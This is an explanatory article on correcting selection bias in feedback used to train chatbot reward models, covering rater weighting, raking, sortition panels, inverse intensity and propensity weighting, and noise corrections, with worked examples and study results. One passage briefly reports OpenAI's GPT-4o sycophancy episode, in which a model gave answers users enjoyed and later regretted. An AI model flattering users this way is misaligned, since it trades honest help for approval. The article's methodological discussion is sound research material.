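New users slow the process without reversing it. Suppose 1,000 people join each round, 46% of them prefer longer answers, and the standard answer remains long. The user base eventually settles at 4,600 people who prefer longer answers (72%) and 1,800 who prefer shorter ones. If both groups stayed at the same rate, the share who prefer longer answers would settle at 46%, the same as among new users.

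Researchers described this loop before chatbots became common. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated a model that sorts data into two classes and repeatedly retrains on data from its current users. Two groups started with 1,000 people each, and each person's chance of staying equalled the model's accuracy for their group. The model served both groups well at first. Then random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and retraining favoured the larger group, which drove away more of the smaller one. After 500 rounds, there was almost no data from the smaller group. This happened because the model minimised its average error at every round, and that average gave less and less weight to the people who were leaving.

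*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) examined whether fairness rules can prevent this. If errors drive people away, keeping the error equal across groups keeps each group's share of users stable. Equalising something else can make the imbalance worse, even if it seems fair. A chatbot developer would first have to find out why people leave, since the reason could be bad answers, price or a better rival.

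Nam and colleagues measured the average mood of each developer's messages to a language-model assistant over four weeks, then checked whether that person used it at all in the next four. Those who wrote more negatively were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. The developers were using an internal tool at work and may have had fewer alternatives than customers of a public chatbot, whose dissatisfaction might have more effect on whether they return.

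ChatGPT's user base has broadened by age, language and country, the opposite of what the loop alone would produce. The loop could still be operating, because a rapid inflow of new users can hide that some groups are leaving at a high rate. A developer could check by comparing return rates between users who earlier expressed different preferences, or whose early messages showed different levels of satisfaction.

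OpenAI first responded to the sycophancy episode with a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This should help with answers that people enjoy at first and regret later. But a company can observe long-term satisfaction in its logs only among people who still use its product. OpenAI also proposed letting interested users test some models before release, but the volunteers are unlikely to be people who were about to stop using ChatGPT.

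## Weight raters to match the population

A developer who knows which groups are underrepresented among its raters can give those groups' judgements more weight. The simplest method is *post-stratification*, which weights groups in a sample so that their shares match those in the target population. Each response gets a weight equal to its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the responses.

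In the running example, heavy users are 20% of the chatbot's 10,000 users but gave 200 of the 280 responses, or 71%, so their weight is 20/71, or 0.28. Light users are 80% of users but gave 29% of responses, so their weight is 80/29, or 2.8. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the developer can instead use 10 and 100, the number of users each response stands for. The 140 heavy users who chose the longer answer then count as 1,400 people, and the 32 light users who chose it count as 3,200. Together they are 46% of the 10,000 users, which is the correct figure. The figure before weighting was 61%.

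To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by its weight. The longer answer then goes from scoring 0.47 higher than the shorter one to scoring 0.16 lower. Weighting works here because both groups supplied some comparisons and, among people who use the chatbot equally often, comparisons are missing at random.

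### What weighting costs

After weighting, 80 light users carry 80% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can shift the result. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of precision as the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise average.

Suppose the responses are independent and each has variance σ². The average of n equally weighted responses has variance σ²/n. With weights w, the variance of the average is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where Σ means the sum over all responses. Setting the two equal gives

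effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, Σw is 200 × 10 + 80 × 100 = 10,000, and Σw² is 200 × 10² + 80 × 100² = 820,000. The effective sample size is 100,000,000 / 820,000, or about 122. The margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to 9. The larger margin is worth accepting, because selection error had made the 280 unweighted responses only about as accurate as answers from 10 randomly chosen users.

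Weighting can add more error than it removes. With 280 responses and these weights, the added noise would do more harm than a selection error below about 3 points. With 28,000 responses, the threshold falls to about 0.3 points, so weighting is more useful for large datasets.

### Raking when only totals are known

A developer who post-stratifies on several traits must know the population share of every combination, such as graduates under 35. *Raking* requires only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first trait, then the second, and so on. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so the procedure repeats until all the totals match.

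The table shows an invented example with 100 raters. In the target population, 30% of people are under 35 and 40% have a degree.

| Group | Raters | Weighted count after matching age | After matching education | After repeating both steps | Final weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, degree | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Under 35, no degree | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 35 or older, degree | 20 | 35 | 23.3 | 20 | 1 |
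| 35 or older, no degree | 20 | 35 | 52.5 | 50 | 2.5 |

The share of raters under 35 is twice what it should be, so the first step halves their weight and multiplies the weight of older raters by 1.75. Graduates then make up 60% of the weighted total instead of the target 40%, and correcting that leaves too few people under 35 (24%). After a few more rounds, the age and graduate shares both match the population. The 100 weighted raters then give about as much precision as 61 equally weighted raters would.

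Raking keeps the relation between traits as it was among the raters. The odds ratio between being young and having a degree is 5 in every column of counts. If the two traits are less closely related in the population, the final counts for the four groups will be wrong even though the totals are right. This biases the result only if the effect of education on preference differs between younger and older people.

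*Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook weighted a very large survey of its users. Facebook first corrected for differences between users who responded and users who didn't, based on what it knew about both. It then matched the respondents to the adult population, by post-stratifying on state, age and gender in the United States and by raking in many other countries. Finally, it capped each weight at ten times the average, which limits the influence of any one person but lets some bias back in. Even with these weights, the survey overestimated American vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points.

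### When weights helped biobanks

Biobanks store biological samples, and many link them to the donors' health records. The donors are volunteers, and researchers have tested whether weighting can make them represent a whole population. In *To weight or not to weight?*, Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024) compared weighted and unweighted results in the Michigan Genomics Initiative, the American programme All of Us, and UK Biobank. They calculated weights for the two American biobanks from a national health survey.

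Weighting made a large difference to estimates of how common diseases were. The median ratio of weighted to unweighted prevalence was 0.61 in Michigan, 0.82 in All of Us and 1.06 in UK Biobank. But weighting hardly changed the strongest associations in a search for diagnoses associated with colorectal cancer.

Salvatore and colleagues also checked an association that was already known. Women get colorectal cancer less often than men, with a female-to-male ratio between about 0.66 and 0.76 in outside statistics. The table gives the odds ratios from the three biobanks. Each person's inverse probability weight is one divided by their estimated chance of joining the biobank.

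| Biobank | Unweighted | Inverse probability weights | Post-stratification weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Genomics Initiative | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All of Us | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| UK Biobank | 0.68 | 0.67 | not calculated |

Weighting helped in Michigan, didn't help in All of Us, and wasn't needed in UK Biobank. Even the improvement in Michigan is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the post-stratified estimate runs from 0.53 to 0.95. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that weighting failed in All of Us because the association differs strongly between racial and ethnic groups.

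The choice of traits also mattered. The All of Us weights used demographic traits such as age, sex, race, income and education, and matching participants on these did not make them resemble the population in health. The inverse probability weights lowered the share of participants with depression only from 25.7% to 23.8%, compared with 7.0% in the national survey. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, because survey participants report their own conditions. The Michigan weights included depression itself, and the share fell from 31.6% to 7.5%.

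*Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested weights on 1,879 known links between genetic variants and diseases, using a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles. The weights reduced the effective sample size from 48,664 to about 11,320, but the weighted analysis still confirmed more of the links, 38.5% compared with 32.2% for the unweighted analysis. The paper's headline figure of 54% more confirmed links is based only on links that one analysis confirmed and the other missed. The weighted analysis alone confirmed 17.8% of the links, and the unweighted analysis alone confirmed 11.5%.

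The weighted analysis also found 114 statistically significant links in the wrong direction, compared with 3 without weights. In the cases that Pimplaskar and colleagues examined closely, a few people with very large weights had reversed the result. An increase in both correct and incorrect findings could also mean that the weighted analysis understated its uncertainty.

Weighting participants can correct for who joins a study, but not for data that goes unrecorded afterwards. In *Reducing Information and Selection Bias in EHR-Linked Biobanks*, Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues simulated both problems. They based the weights on the exact selection probabilities and filled in missing values with statistical predictions. In samples of 10,000, the best combination had an error of 3.8% when values were missing at random and 23% when they were not. Similarly, weighting raters can correct for who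 takes part, but not for raters who skip the comparisons they find distasteful.

### Copying the judgements of underrepresented raters

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to people who label text. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) calculates the usual post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, and rounds them. It then includes each judgement in the dataset as many times as its rounded weight, so any training program can use the dataset, even if it doesn't support weights.

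A test of PAIR used 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. From these labels, it simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six judgements of each type per tweet. Deleting three type B judgements per tweet left an unbalanced set of six and three, which gave weights of 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gave 1 and 2, so PAIR added one copy of each remaining type B judgement.

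The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of the original annotators who had called each tweet offensive. When the data were unbalanced, the average gap grew as the two types of annotator differed more. With PAIR, it stayed close to the gap for the representative data. But the F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no decisions match the labels, hardly differed between datasets.

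Suppose 80% of the population finds a tweet offensive, including 60% of type A and everyone of type B. The unbalanced set would put the share at 73%, which is wrong but still a majority, so the tweet would still be labeled offensive. A reward model can likewise pick the better of two responses but exaggerate the gap between them, so accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of weighting.

For hate speech, PAIR did not improve calibration or F1. Only 16.7% of the original labels were positive, which Eckman and colleagues think left too few examples for the adjustment to matter. Results were better on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labelled positive. The simulation was favourable to PAIR because the annotators differed systematically only in type, and the researchers knew everyone's type.

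### Panels drawn by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to match 1,394 real raters from PRISM, whose participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, to American adults. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10% of its target had 145 people.

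Many different panels of 145 raters meet the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each panel a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters who match on all seven traits have the same chance.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the *soft panel*, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection. Both schemes gave raters equal influence before weighting, regardless of how many comparisons they had supplied.

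The running example weighted people by one over their probability of responding. That probability describes how people entered the skewed pool, so dividing by it undoes the skew. Here the weights are the lottery's selection probabilities themselves, because the lottery selects from that pool to make a balanced panel and its probabilities already contain the correction.

Suppose the developer wants to draw a panel of 100 that matches all users from the 280 respondents in the running example. It needs 20 of the 200 heavy users and all 80 light users, so their chances of selection are 10% and 100%, the same ratio as the weights of 10 and 100. Weighting the respondents by the inverse of these chances would give heavy users 96% of the total weight and put support for the longer answer at 69%, further from the truth than the unweighted figure.

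The researchers tuned Meta's Llama models with direct preference optimisation. They tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons. The soft panel's version beat it in 52.0%, where 50% would be a tie.

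### What the panel's success can be credited to

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback produced models closer to the public's values. Their own mathematics makes this hard to accept as the full explanation. Let L be the average loss on one rater's comparisons and π that rater's chance of selection. The hard panel minimises the average of L over its 145 members. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, this objective becomes

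(1/145) × Σ(π × L)

where the sum runs over all 1,394 raters. That is exactly the soft panel's objective. The two schemes therefore aim at the same demographic balance, and balance alone can't explain why one did so much better.

One possible reason is chance, because the researchers drew only one panel, and its 145 members may have had tastes that happened to suit the test. Another is repetition. The researchers trained every version for the same number of steps, so the model trained on each of the hard panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, but on each of the full pool's 57,750 only twice. When they retrained the hard panel's model for fewer steps, until its parameters had changed about as much as the full pool's, the ranking stayed the same. But that model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A useful control would be a model trained for equally long on comparisons from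 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas.

Also, only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's US locale, and 27 were in Britain. Yet the hard panel's model beat a model trained on 230 raters from PRISM's representative American sample in 57.6% of comparisons, which is surprising if the test measures closeness to American values. GPT-5.2's rankings may instead reflect the style of the winning model's answers. The rankings were consistent when repeated, but no Americans judged the answers.

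The soft panel provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same data as the full pool. Its advantage is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%, and that interval doesn't account for how the result might vary if the models were retrained. Unlike the full pool, the soft panel both equalised raters' influence and weighted them demographically, so either change could have produced the two-point advantage.

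### Whether weights still matter in large networks

Multiplying each example's loss by a weight changes what a model learns only if the model must fit some examples less well to fit others better. A network large enough to fit every training example doesn't have to do this. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with weights as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after many passes through the data, models trained with different weights made similar predictions. The same happened when they tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

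Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but nobody knew how strong the penalty needed to be for the weights to work as intended. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiments and found that the penalty helped in one task but not when one class was much rarer than the other.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weighting helps early in training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four more evenly, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order in which a large network learns but not the solution it eventually reaches.

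Weights keep their effect when developers retrain only a network's last layer and that layer can't fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the weights must then be stronger than the usual ratio. For a simplified problem with two classes, they derive the weight that makes the error rates equal:

weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the rarer class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. If π and δ are both 0.2, the weight is 7, although r is only 4. At the same π, no finite weight equalises the errors if δ is 0.4 or more. Equalising error rates is a different aim from matching a population, so a developer should not use this formula to weight raters. But it suggests that weights correct for an average may be too weak for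 training.

None of these experiments trained a large reward model, and whether weights would affect one depends on the preference data. When raters disagree about the same two answers, no network can fit all their choices, so weights continue to matter. PAIR had this kind of disagreement, with up to 12 conflicting labels per tweet. When people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, most comparisons are unique and a large network could memorise them all. The effect of weights then depends on stopping training early. The soft panel's two passes through the data may have been few enough, but Sana and colleagues did not test this.

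Discarding data can work where weighting it doesn't. According to Stromberg and colleagues, dropping examples from the common class still helps rare classes when a network can fit all its training data. The sortition result can therefore be read more favourably. The hard panel may have done better because leaving people out changes what a large network learns, while reducing their weight doesn't.

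Weights are more dependable for evaluating a model than for training it. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in an American health survey that deliberately included extra older people. They measured how often a model assigned a higher risk to a person with diabetes than to a person without it. One model's score was 74% in the sample and 78% after weighting to match the population. Training with weights raised another model's weighted score from 81% to 83%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but slightly lowered it in a further test. Oh and colleagues recommend weighting the evaluation if researchers can make only one change.

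### When demographic traits miss the relevant difference

Demographic weights can fail even if training uses them perfectly, because people of the same age, sex and education want different things from a chatbot. Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". If age and education were unrelated to the preference in the raking example, weighting would have cut the developer's effective sample from 100 raters to 61 without reducing bias.

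Weighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the light users who respond are mostly people annoyed by long answers, so only 8 of the 80 choose the longer answer, although 40% of all light users prefer it. The unweighted result is 148 of 280, or 53%, which is 7 points too high. Weights of 10 and 100 lower it to 22%, which is 24 points too low. Before weighting, having too few light users raised the estimate, and the unusual preferences of those who responded lowered it, so the two errors partly cancelled. Weighting removed the first error and magnified the second.

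The best reply is to weight by traits more closely related to the preference than demographics are. Frequency of use, which corrected the running example, is one such trait, and depression played a similar role in the Michigan weights. A developer could ask its raters questions about AI use and trust in AI taken from a high-quality national survey, then rake the weights so that the raters' answers match the survey's results. The correction would still depend on raters having preferences similar to those of other people who gave the same answers.

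Quotas can also be defended on grounds other than prediction. If raters have authority because they represent the public, a community may be entitled to its share of places on the panel whether or not its members judge differently from other people. That is a reason to recruit a balanced panel, but it doesn't show that the panel's preferences match the public's.

### Which rater pools can use these weights

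The arithmetic of post-stratification and raking carries over to AI feedback unchanged. Developers have an advantage over biobanks when the target population is their current users, because they can count all of them in their logs. To represent a whole country, they depend on outside surveys.

Weighting is most promising for paid raters with known traits who judge contested questions. The evidence that it improves a finished language model is still weak, since PAIR relied on simulated annotators and the soft panel gained only two points. A developer should therefore start by weighting its evaluation data and report the results with and without weights, along with the effective sample size. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the developer has reason to try weighted training or to recruit more raters from underrepresented groups.

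## Weight each piece of feedback by how likely it was to be given

Post-stratification gives every member of a group the same weight. That suits paid raters, who judge whatever appears on the screen. But a chatbot user may ignore fifty answers and react to the next one because it was wrong, so the chance of a reaction changes from answer to answer. Health researchers face the same problem with patients who come in more often when they are sicker. One remedy is *inverse intensity weighting*, which weights each recorded observation by one over the relative rate at which such observations occur. Vader and colleagues used it on the transplant patients.

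Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. Over a month, satisfied users give an average of 0.1 ratings each and dissatisfied users 0.3, and all the ratings are honest. The developer receives 800 positive and 600 negative ratings, so 43% of ratings are negative although only 20% of users are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied users give ratings three times as often, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 1/3. The 600 negative ratings then count as 200 against 800 positive ones, and the negative share falls to the correct 20%.

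### The rate model and the weighted equation

The method has two steps, which Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025) set out in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias*. The researcher first models how often each person yields an observation:

rate at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(γ × Z(t))

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate that everyone shares at time t, Z(t) is the recorded facts about the person, and γ measures how strongly those facts raise or lower the rate. For a patient, Z might include age and the last recorded score on a depression questionnaire. For a chatbot user, it might include the topic, the length of the session so far, and whether the user has just repeated a question. In the example, if Z is 1 for dissatisfied users and 0 for satisfied ones, exp(γ) is 3. The usual way to estimate γ is to compare each person who yields an observation with everyone else who could have yielded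 one at that moment.

The second step uses the estimated rates as weights. To find the average β of some quantity Y, the researcher solves

Σ (Y − β) / exp(γ × Z) = 0

where the sum runs over all recorded observations. The solution is a weighted average in which each observation has the weight 1/exp(γ × Z). Researchers who want more than an average replace β with a formula for how Y depends on time, treatment or other traits. The baseline rate doesn't appear in the weights because it is the same for everyone at a given moment. An analysis of something that changes over time must therefore include time in that formula, or busy periods will count for too much.

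A developer can also train a reward model with these weights, subject to the earlier doubts about whether weights affect large networks.

### What the weights assume

The weights remove the error only if, given the recorded facts, the chance of an observation at any moment is unrelated to the value of Y at that moment. This is the missing-at-random condition applied to every point in time. For example, if depressed patients return sooner after a high score, the weights can allow for this because the score is on file, but they can't allow for a patient who comes in because they feel much worse that day than their record would suggest.

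Chatbot ratings often resemble the second case, since a user reads an answer and reacts to that same answer. The developer has the text of the answer, which has no equivalent in a clinic, and can include its length, topic and obvious errors in the rate model. But the log doesn't record how the user felt about the answer.

If the log recorded every user's satisfaction, the developer could count the dissatisfied users directly. A real log would at best contain a stand-in, such as whether the user repeated a question. Suppose 80% of dissatisfied users and 10% of satisfied users repeat a question. The 2,400 users who do so then give an average of 0.23 ratings each, and the other 7,600 give 0.11. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's rate lowers the negative share from 43% to 31%, about half the necessary correction. A better stand-in would bring the result closer to the true 20%,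 and the same weights would help correct other findings from the ratings, such as which style of answer people like.

Positivity must also hold at each moment the analysis covers. No weight can represent a user whose app has no rating button. Users who could react but almost never do are a practical problem, because someone who reacts at one thousandth of the typical rate gets 1,000 times the typical weight.

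Finally, the model that predicts how likely feedback is to be given has to be right. If long sessions make people more likely to rate coding answers but less likely to rate small talk, a model with a single effect for session length will give the wrong weights to both.

### Users who never give feedback

A developer needs more than a file of ratings to weight feedback correctly, because the file leaves out people who gave none. Zhang and colleagues prove that leaving out people with no follow-up biases the estimate of γ, which then gives the wrong weights. For any given γ, the omission doesn't change the weighted equation, because a person with no observations adds nothing to it.

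In the example, suppose each user's ratings arrive at random at the stated rates. About 761 satisfied users and 518 dissatisfied users then give at least one rating during the month. A developer with only these users' records would see 800 ratings from the satisfied group and 600 from the dissatisfied group, or 1.05 and 1.16 per person. The developer would therefore estimate the ratio of the two rates as 1.10, when the true ratio is 3. Dividing the 600 negative ratings by 1.10 gives 545, so the corrected negative share is still just over 40%. This is the proportion of dissatisfied people among those who rated anything, because the weights correct for people who rate more than once but not for the 87% of users who never rate.

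The developer can detect this by dividing 1 by the estimated rate for each rating and adding up the results. With the true rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the total is 10,000, the number of users, but with the rates from the incomplete file it is about 1,280.

Zhang and colleagues found that the bias in γ shrinks as people are observed for longer or at a higher baseline rate, and that only the product of observation time and baseline rate matters when rates and traits both stay constant. If the chatbot's developer waited ten months instead of one, omitting silent users would give a share of 27%, and after thirty months it would give 21%. In the researchers' simulations, recruiting more people did not change the bias once the sample was reasonably large.

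In one simulation where patients' disease improved over time, omitting those with no follow-up biased the estimates even though the timing of visits was unrelated to health. Patients who never return have only their first score on file, which tends to be high. Omitting them removes many weeks in which a high last score was followed by no visit, so in the remaining data, high scores appear to bring people back. Improving a chatbot during a study could create the same false pattern.

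Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using the first 16 weeks of STAR*D, a large American trial of depression treatments. Of its 4,041 patients, 481 (12%) had no follow-up assessment. When the rate model included everyone, the average depression score over the period was about 10.1 on a scale from 0 to 27. Excluding those 481 patients lowered it to 9.8, which made the treatment look slightly more effective. The exclusion changed the rate model more, making retired patients appear to come in more often than employed ones, whereas the full model showed them coming in less often.

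The distortion in STAR*D was small because most patients came back several times. Feedback on chatbots is much sparser, as the thumbs ratings of Google's coding assistant showed. Omitting silent users could therefore distort chatbot results far more than omitting silent patients distorted the trial's.

Researchers often unintentionally leave out people who were never measured. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of statins and blood sugar whose dataset consisted of patients with a blood sugar measurement on file. A published file of chatbot votes has the same defect because it omits people who read the answers and left without voting. The remedy is to build the dataset from a list of people instead of a list of measurements, and to keep each person in it from the day they join until observation ends. A developer would start with all accounts, the dates each was active and the answers each received.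 Someone who has only the ratings can't reconstruct this information.

### Users who leave

Some people stop appearing altogether, possibly because of the quantity being studied. Dropout for that reason is called *informative dropout*. The weights described so far correct for how often people come in while they remain under observation, but not for which people remain.

Stefan and Pullenayegum (2026) add a second factor in *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout*. Each observation gets the weight

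1 / (relative visit rate × probability of not yet having dropped out)

so a patient who stayed although similar patients left also represents those who left. Both factors may depend on the person's recorded history, including earlier scores.

The earlier chatbot made longer answers standard and in each round kept 90% of the users who preferred them and 70% of the others. If the developer had asked everyone about this preference at sign-up, it could use their answers to estimate the original users' views on something else. After one round, weighting the remaining users who preferred longer answers by 1/0.9 and the others by 1/0.7 restores the original counts of 4,600 and 5,400. This works if the people who stayed have the same views as people with the same stated preference who left.

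The weights grow with every round. After ten rounds, only about 150 users who prefer shorter answers are left, and each has a weight of 35. *Trimming* means capping the largest weights, as Facebook did in its survey. It makes the result more stable but adds some bias. If the developer caps the weights at 10, the group's weighted share is 25%, compared with 9% without weights and 54% in the original population.

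Stefan and Pullenayegum measured this trade-off in simulations based on STAR*D. They estimated the area under the curve of average depression scores over 16 weeks, which was about 163 under their settings. Each simulated study had 200 patients, and a higher score made a patient more likely to drop out. The table shows results for their combined weights. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the patients, contained the true value.

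| Patients lost to informative dropout | Trimming | Bias | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | −0.19 | 2.8 | 96% |
| 20% | At the 99th percentile | −0.60 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 80% | None | −3.4 | 14 | 78% |
| 80% | At the 99.5th percentile | −4.7 | 7.2 | 83% |
| 80% | At the 99th percentile | −5.4 | 5.7 | 78% |

With 80% dropout, intervals from the standard formula did even worse than those in the table, containing the true value only 69% of the time without trimming. Trimming at the 99th percentile increased the bias from 3.4 to 5.4 but reduced the typical total error, which combines bias and spread, from about 14 to 8. The 20% and 80% rows also differ in how strongly dropout depended on depression. Each extra point on the depression score multiplied the odds of dropping out at a visit by 1.6 in the 20% row and 4.5 in the 80% row, so the table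 can't show how much of the deterioration comes from losing more people.

As the simulated samples grew, the bias in estimates from the untrimmed combined weights approached zero, while estimates from weights that ignored dropout stayed biased. The combined weights also did better than the weights that ignored dropout when the researchers deliberately used a slightly wrong dropout model. In the real STAR*D data, patients who left early had often not improved enough. Allowing for dropout gave somewhat higher depression scores after the fourth week, but the two estimates were close again near week 12.

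The method requires the date each person dropped out, which is the main obstacle to using it for a chatbot. STAR*D recorded when and why patients left, but chatbot users seldom announce that they are leaving. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest counting lupus patients, who should be seen every six months, as dropouts after two years without a visit. A developer could likewise choose a cut-off, but people who use a chatbot only for their annual tax return would look like former users for most of the year.

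A formula that Stefan and Pullenayegum derive for patients who can drop out only at a visit suggests a less abrupt approach. The probability that someone is still active after a period of silence is

exp(−m) / (exp(−m) + odds of having left at the last visit)

where m is the number of visits expected during that period from someone still active. For a user who normally has one session a week and had a 10% chance of leaving after the last one, the probability is 77% after one silent week, 31% after three and 6% after five. The developer would still need some confirmed departures, such as cancelled subscriptions, to estimate the odds of leaving, and people who cancel may differ from those who drift away.

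### From film ratings to reward models

Developers of search engines and recommender systems faced this problem before chatbot developers did. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) addresses it for clicks on search results. People can click only on results they have looked at, and they look at the top of the page more than the bottom. The paper corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, called the *propensity*, which is another name for a response probability. The same reasoning applies to star ratings of films, because people choose which films to rate. Schnabel and colleagues addressed that case, also in 2016.

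For a reward model, the propensity-weighted loss is

(1/N) × Σ (loss on a rated answer / p)

where N is the number of answers shown, p is the probability that an answer receives a rating, and the sum runs over the rated answers. Each answer has a probability p of entering the sum and counts 1/p times if it does, so on average it contributes exactly its own loss. This is inverse intensity weighting for a single opportunity to react instead of a rate over time. It likewise requires correct probabilities, none of which may be zero.

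Star ratings are easier to correct than clicks because the website records which films each person rated. If someone doesn't click on a search result, they may have disliked it or never seen it. In chatbot data, thumbs ratings are like star ratings, and copied answers are like clicks.

CausalRM, published in 2026, is the closest counterpart for language models. It trains a reward model on feedback from ordinary use. Propensity weights adjust how much each rating counts, and a separate noise correction handles ratings that misreport what the user thought, for example because someone pressed the wrong button.

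Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, derive a noise correction of this kind. Let μ be the probability that a liked answer receives a negative rating and ν the probability that a disliked answer receives a positive one. Then

observed positive share = (1 − μ − ν) × true positive share + ν

If μ is 10%, ν is 20% and 60% of ratings are positive, the true share is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 57%. For training, the corrected loss on a positive rating is

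[(1 − ν) × L₁ − μ × L₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

where L₁ is the loss if the user liked the answer and L₀ the loss if they didn't. A negative rating gets the same expression with μ and ν swapped and L₁ and L₀ swapped. With the error rates above, a liked answer receives a positive rating 90% of the time and a negative one 10% of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions makes the L₀ terms cancel and leaves exactly L₁.

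Pan and colleagues note that the error rates μ and ν generally can't be estimated from noisy feedback alone, especially since they vary from answer to answer. *CleanRM* therefore uses a small set of trusted judgements from experts or repeated annotation, and adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ones on similar texts.

This assumes each answer has one true rating, which may not hold for a varied population. One of Pan and colleagues' examples contrasts an answer offering practical help with one offering sympathy. They assume the true preference is for practical help and treat choices of the sympathetic answer as noise. If the people who want sympathy are a minority of the target population, this correction removes a real preference. The people who supply the trusted judgements decide what counts as an error, so they need to represent the target population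 too.

### When the only signal is a copy

An uncopied answer is ambiguous, so copies need a different correction. Wang, who also led the work on CausalRM, developed one with colleagues called ImplicitRM. It uses one model to estimate the probability that the user liked an answer and another to estimate the probability that the user was inclined to act.

Suppose these estimates are 60% and 50% for an answer that nobody copied. The chance of a copy was 30%. The remaining 70% consists of a 30% chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it and a 40% chance that the user disliked it. ImplicitRM therefore counts the answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked. It trains both models on fractions like these, recalculates them, and repeats.

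Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that already contained a score for each answer. They split the scores at the median into likes and dislikes, turned some of the likes into simulated copies, and checked how well each reward model recovered the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

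| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, with propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Allow for uncopied likes, equally likely everywhere | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain propensity weighting made predictions worse on the first dataset, hardly changed them on the second and improved them a little on the third. It still counted every uncopied answer as disliked, and changing an answer's weight doesn't correct its label. More elaborate versions of propensity weighting did better, but not as well as ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected model was largest when few liked answers were copied. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when 10% of liked answers were copied, and 0.10 higher when 90% were.

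Wang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels concern how harmful an answer is, to tune two language models. They tested the tuned models on HarmBench and WildGuardMix, two collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged safe for a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

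| Reward model used for tuning | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84% | 77% |
| A refined form of propensity weighting | 88% | 82% |
| ImplicitRM | 93% | 88% |

For a smaller Qwen3 model, ImplicitRM also raised the share, from 91% to 98% on HarmBench and from 81% to 90% on WildGuardMix.

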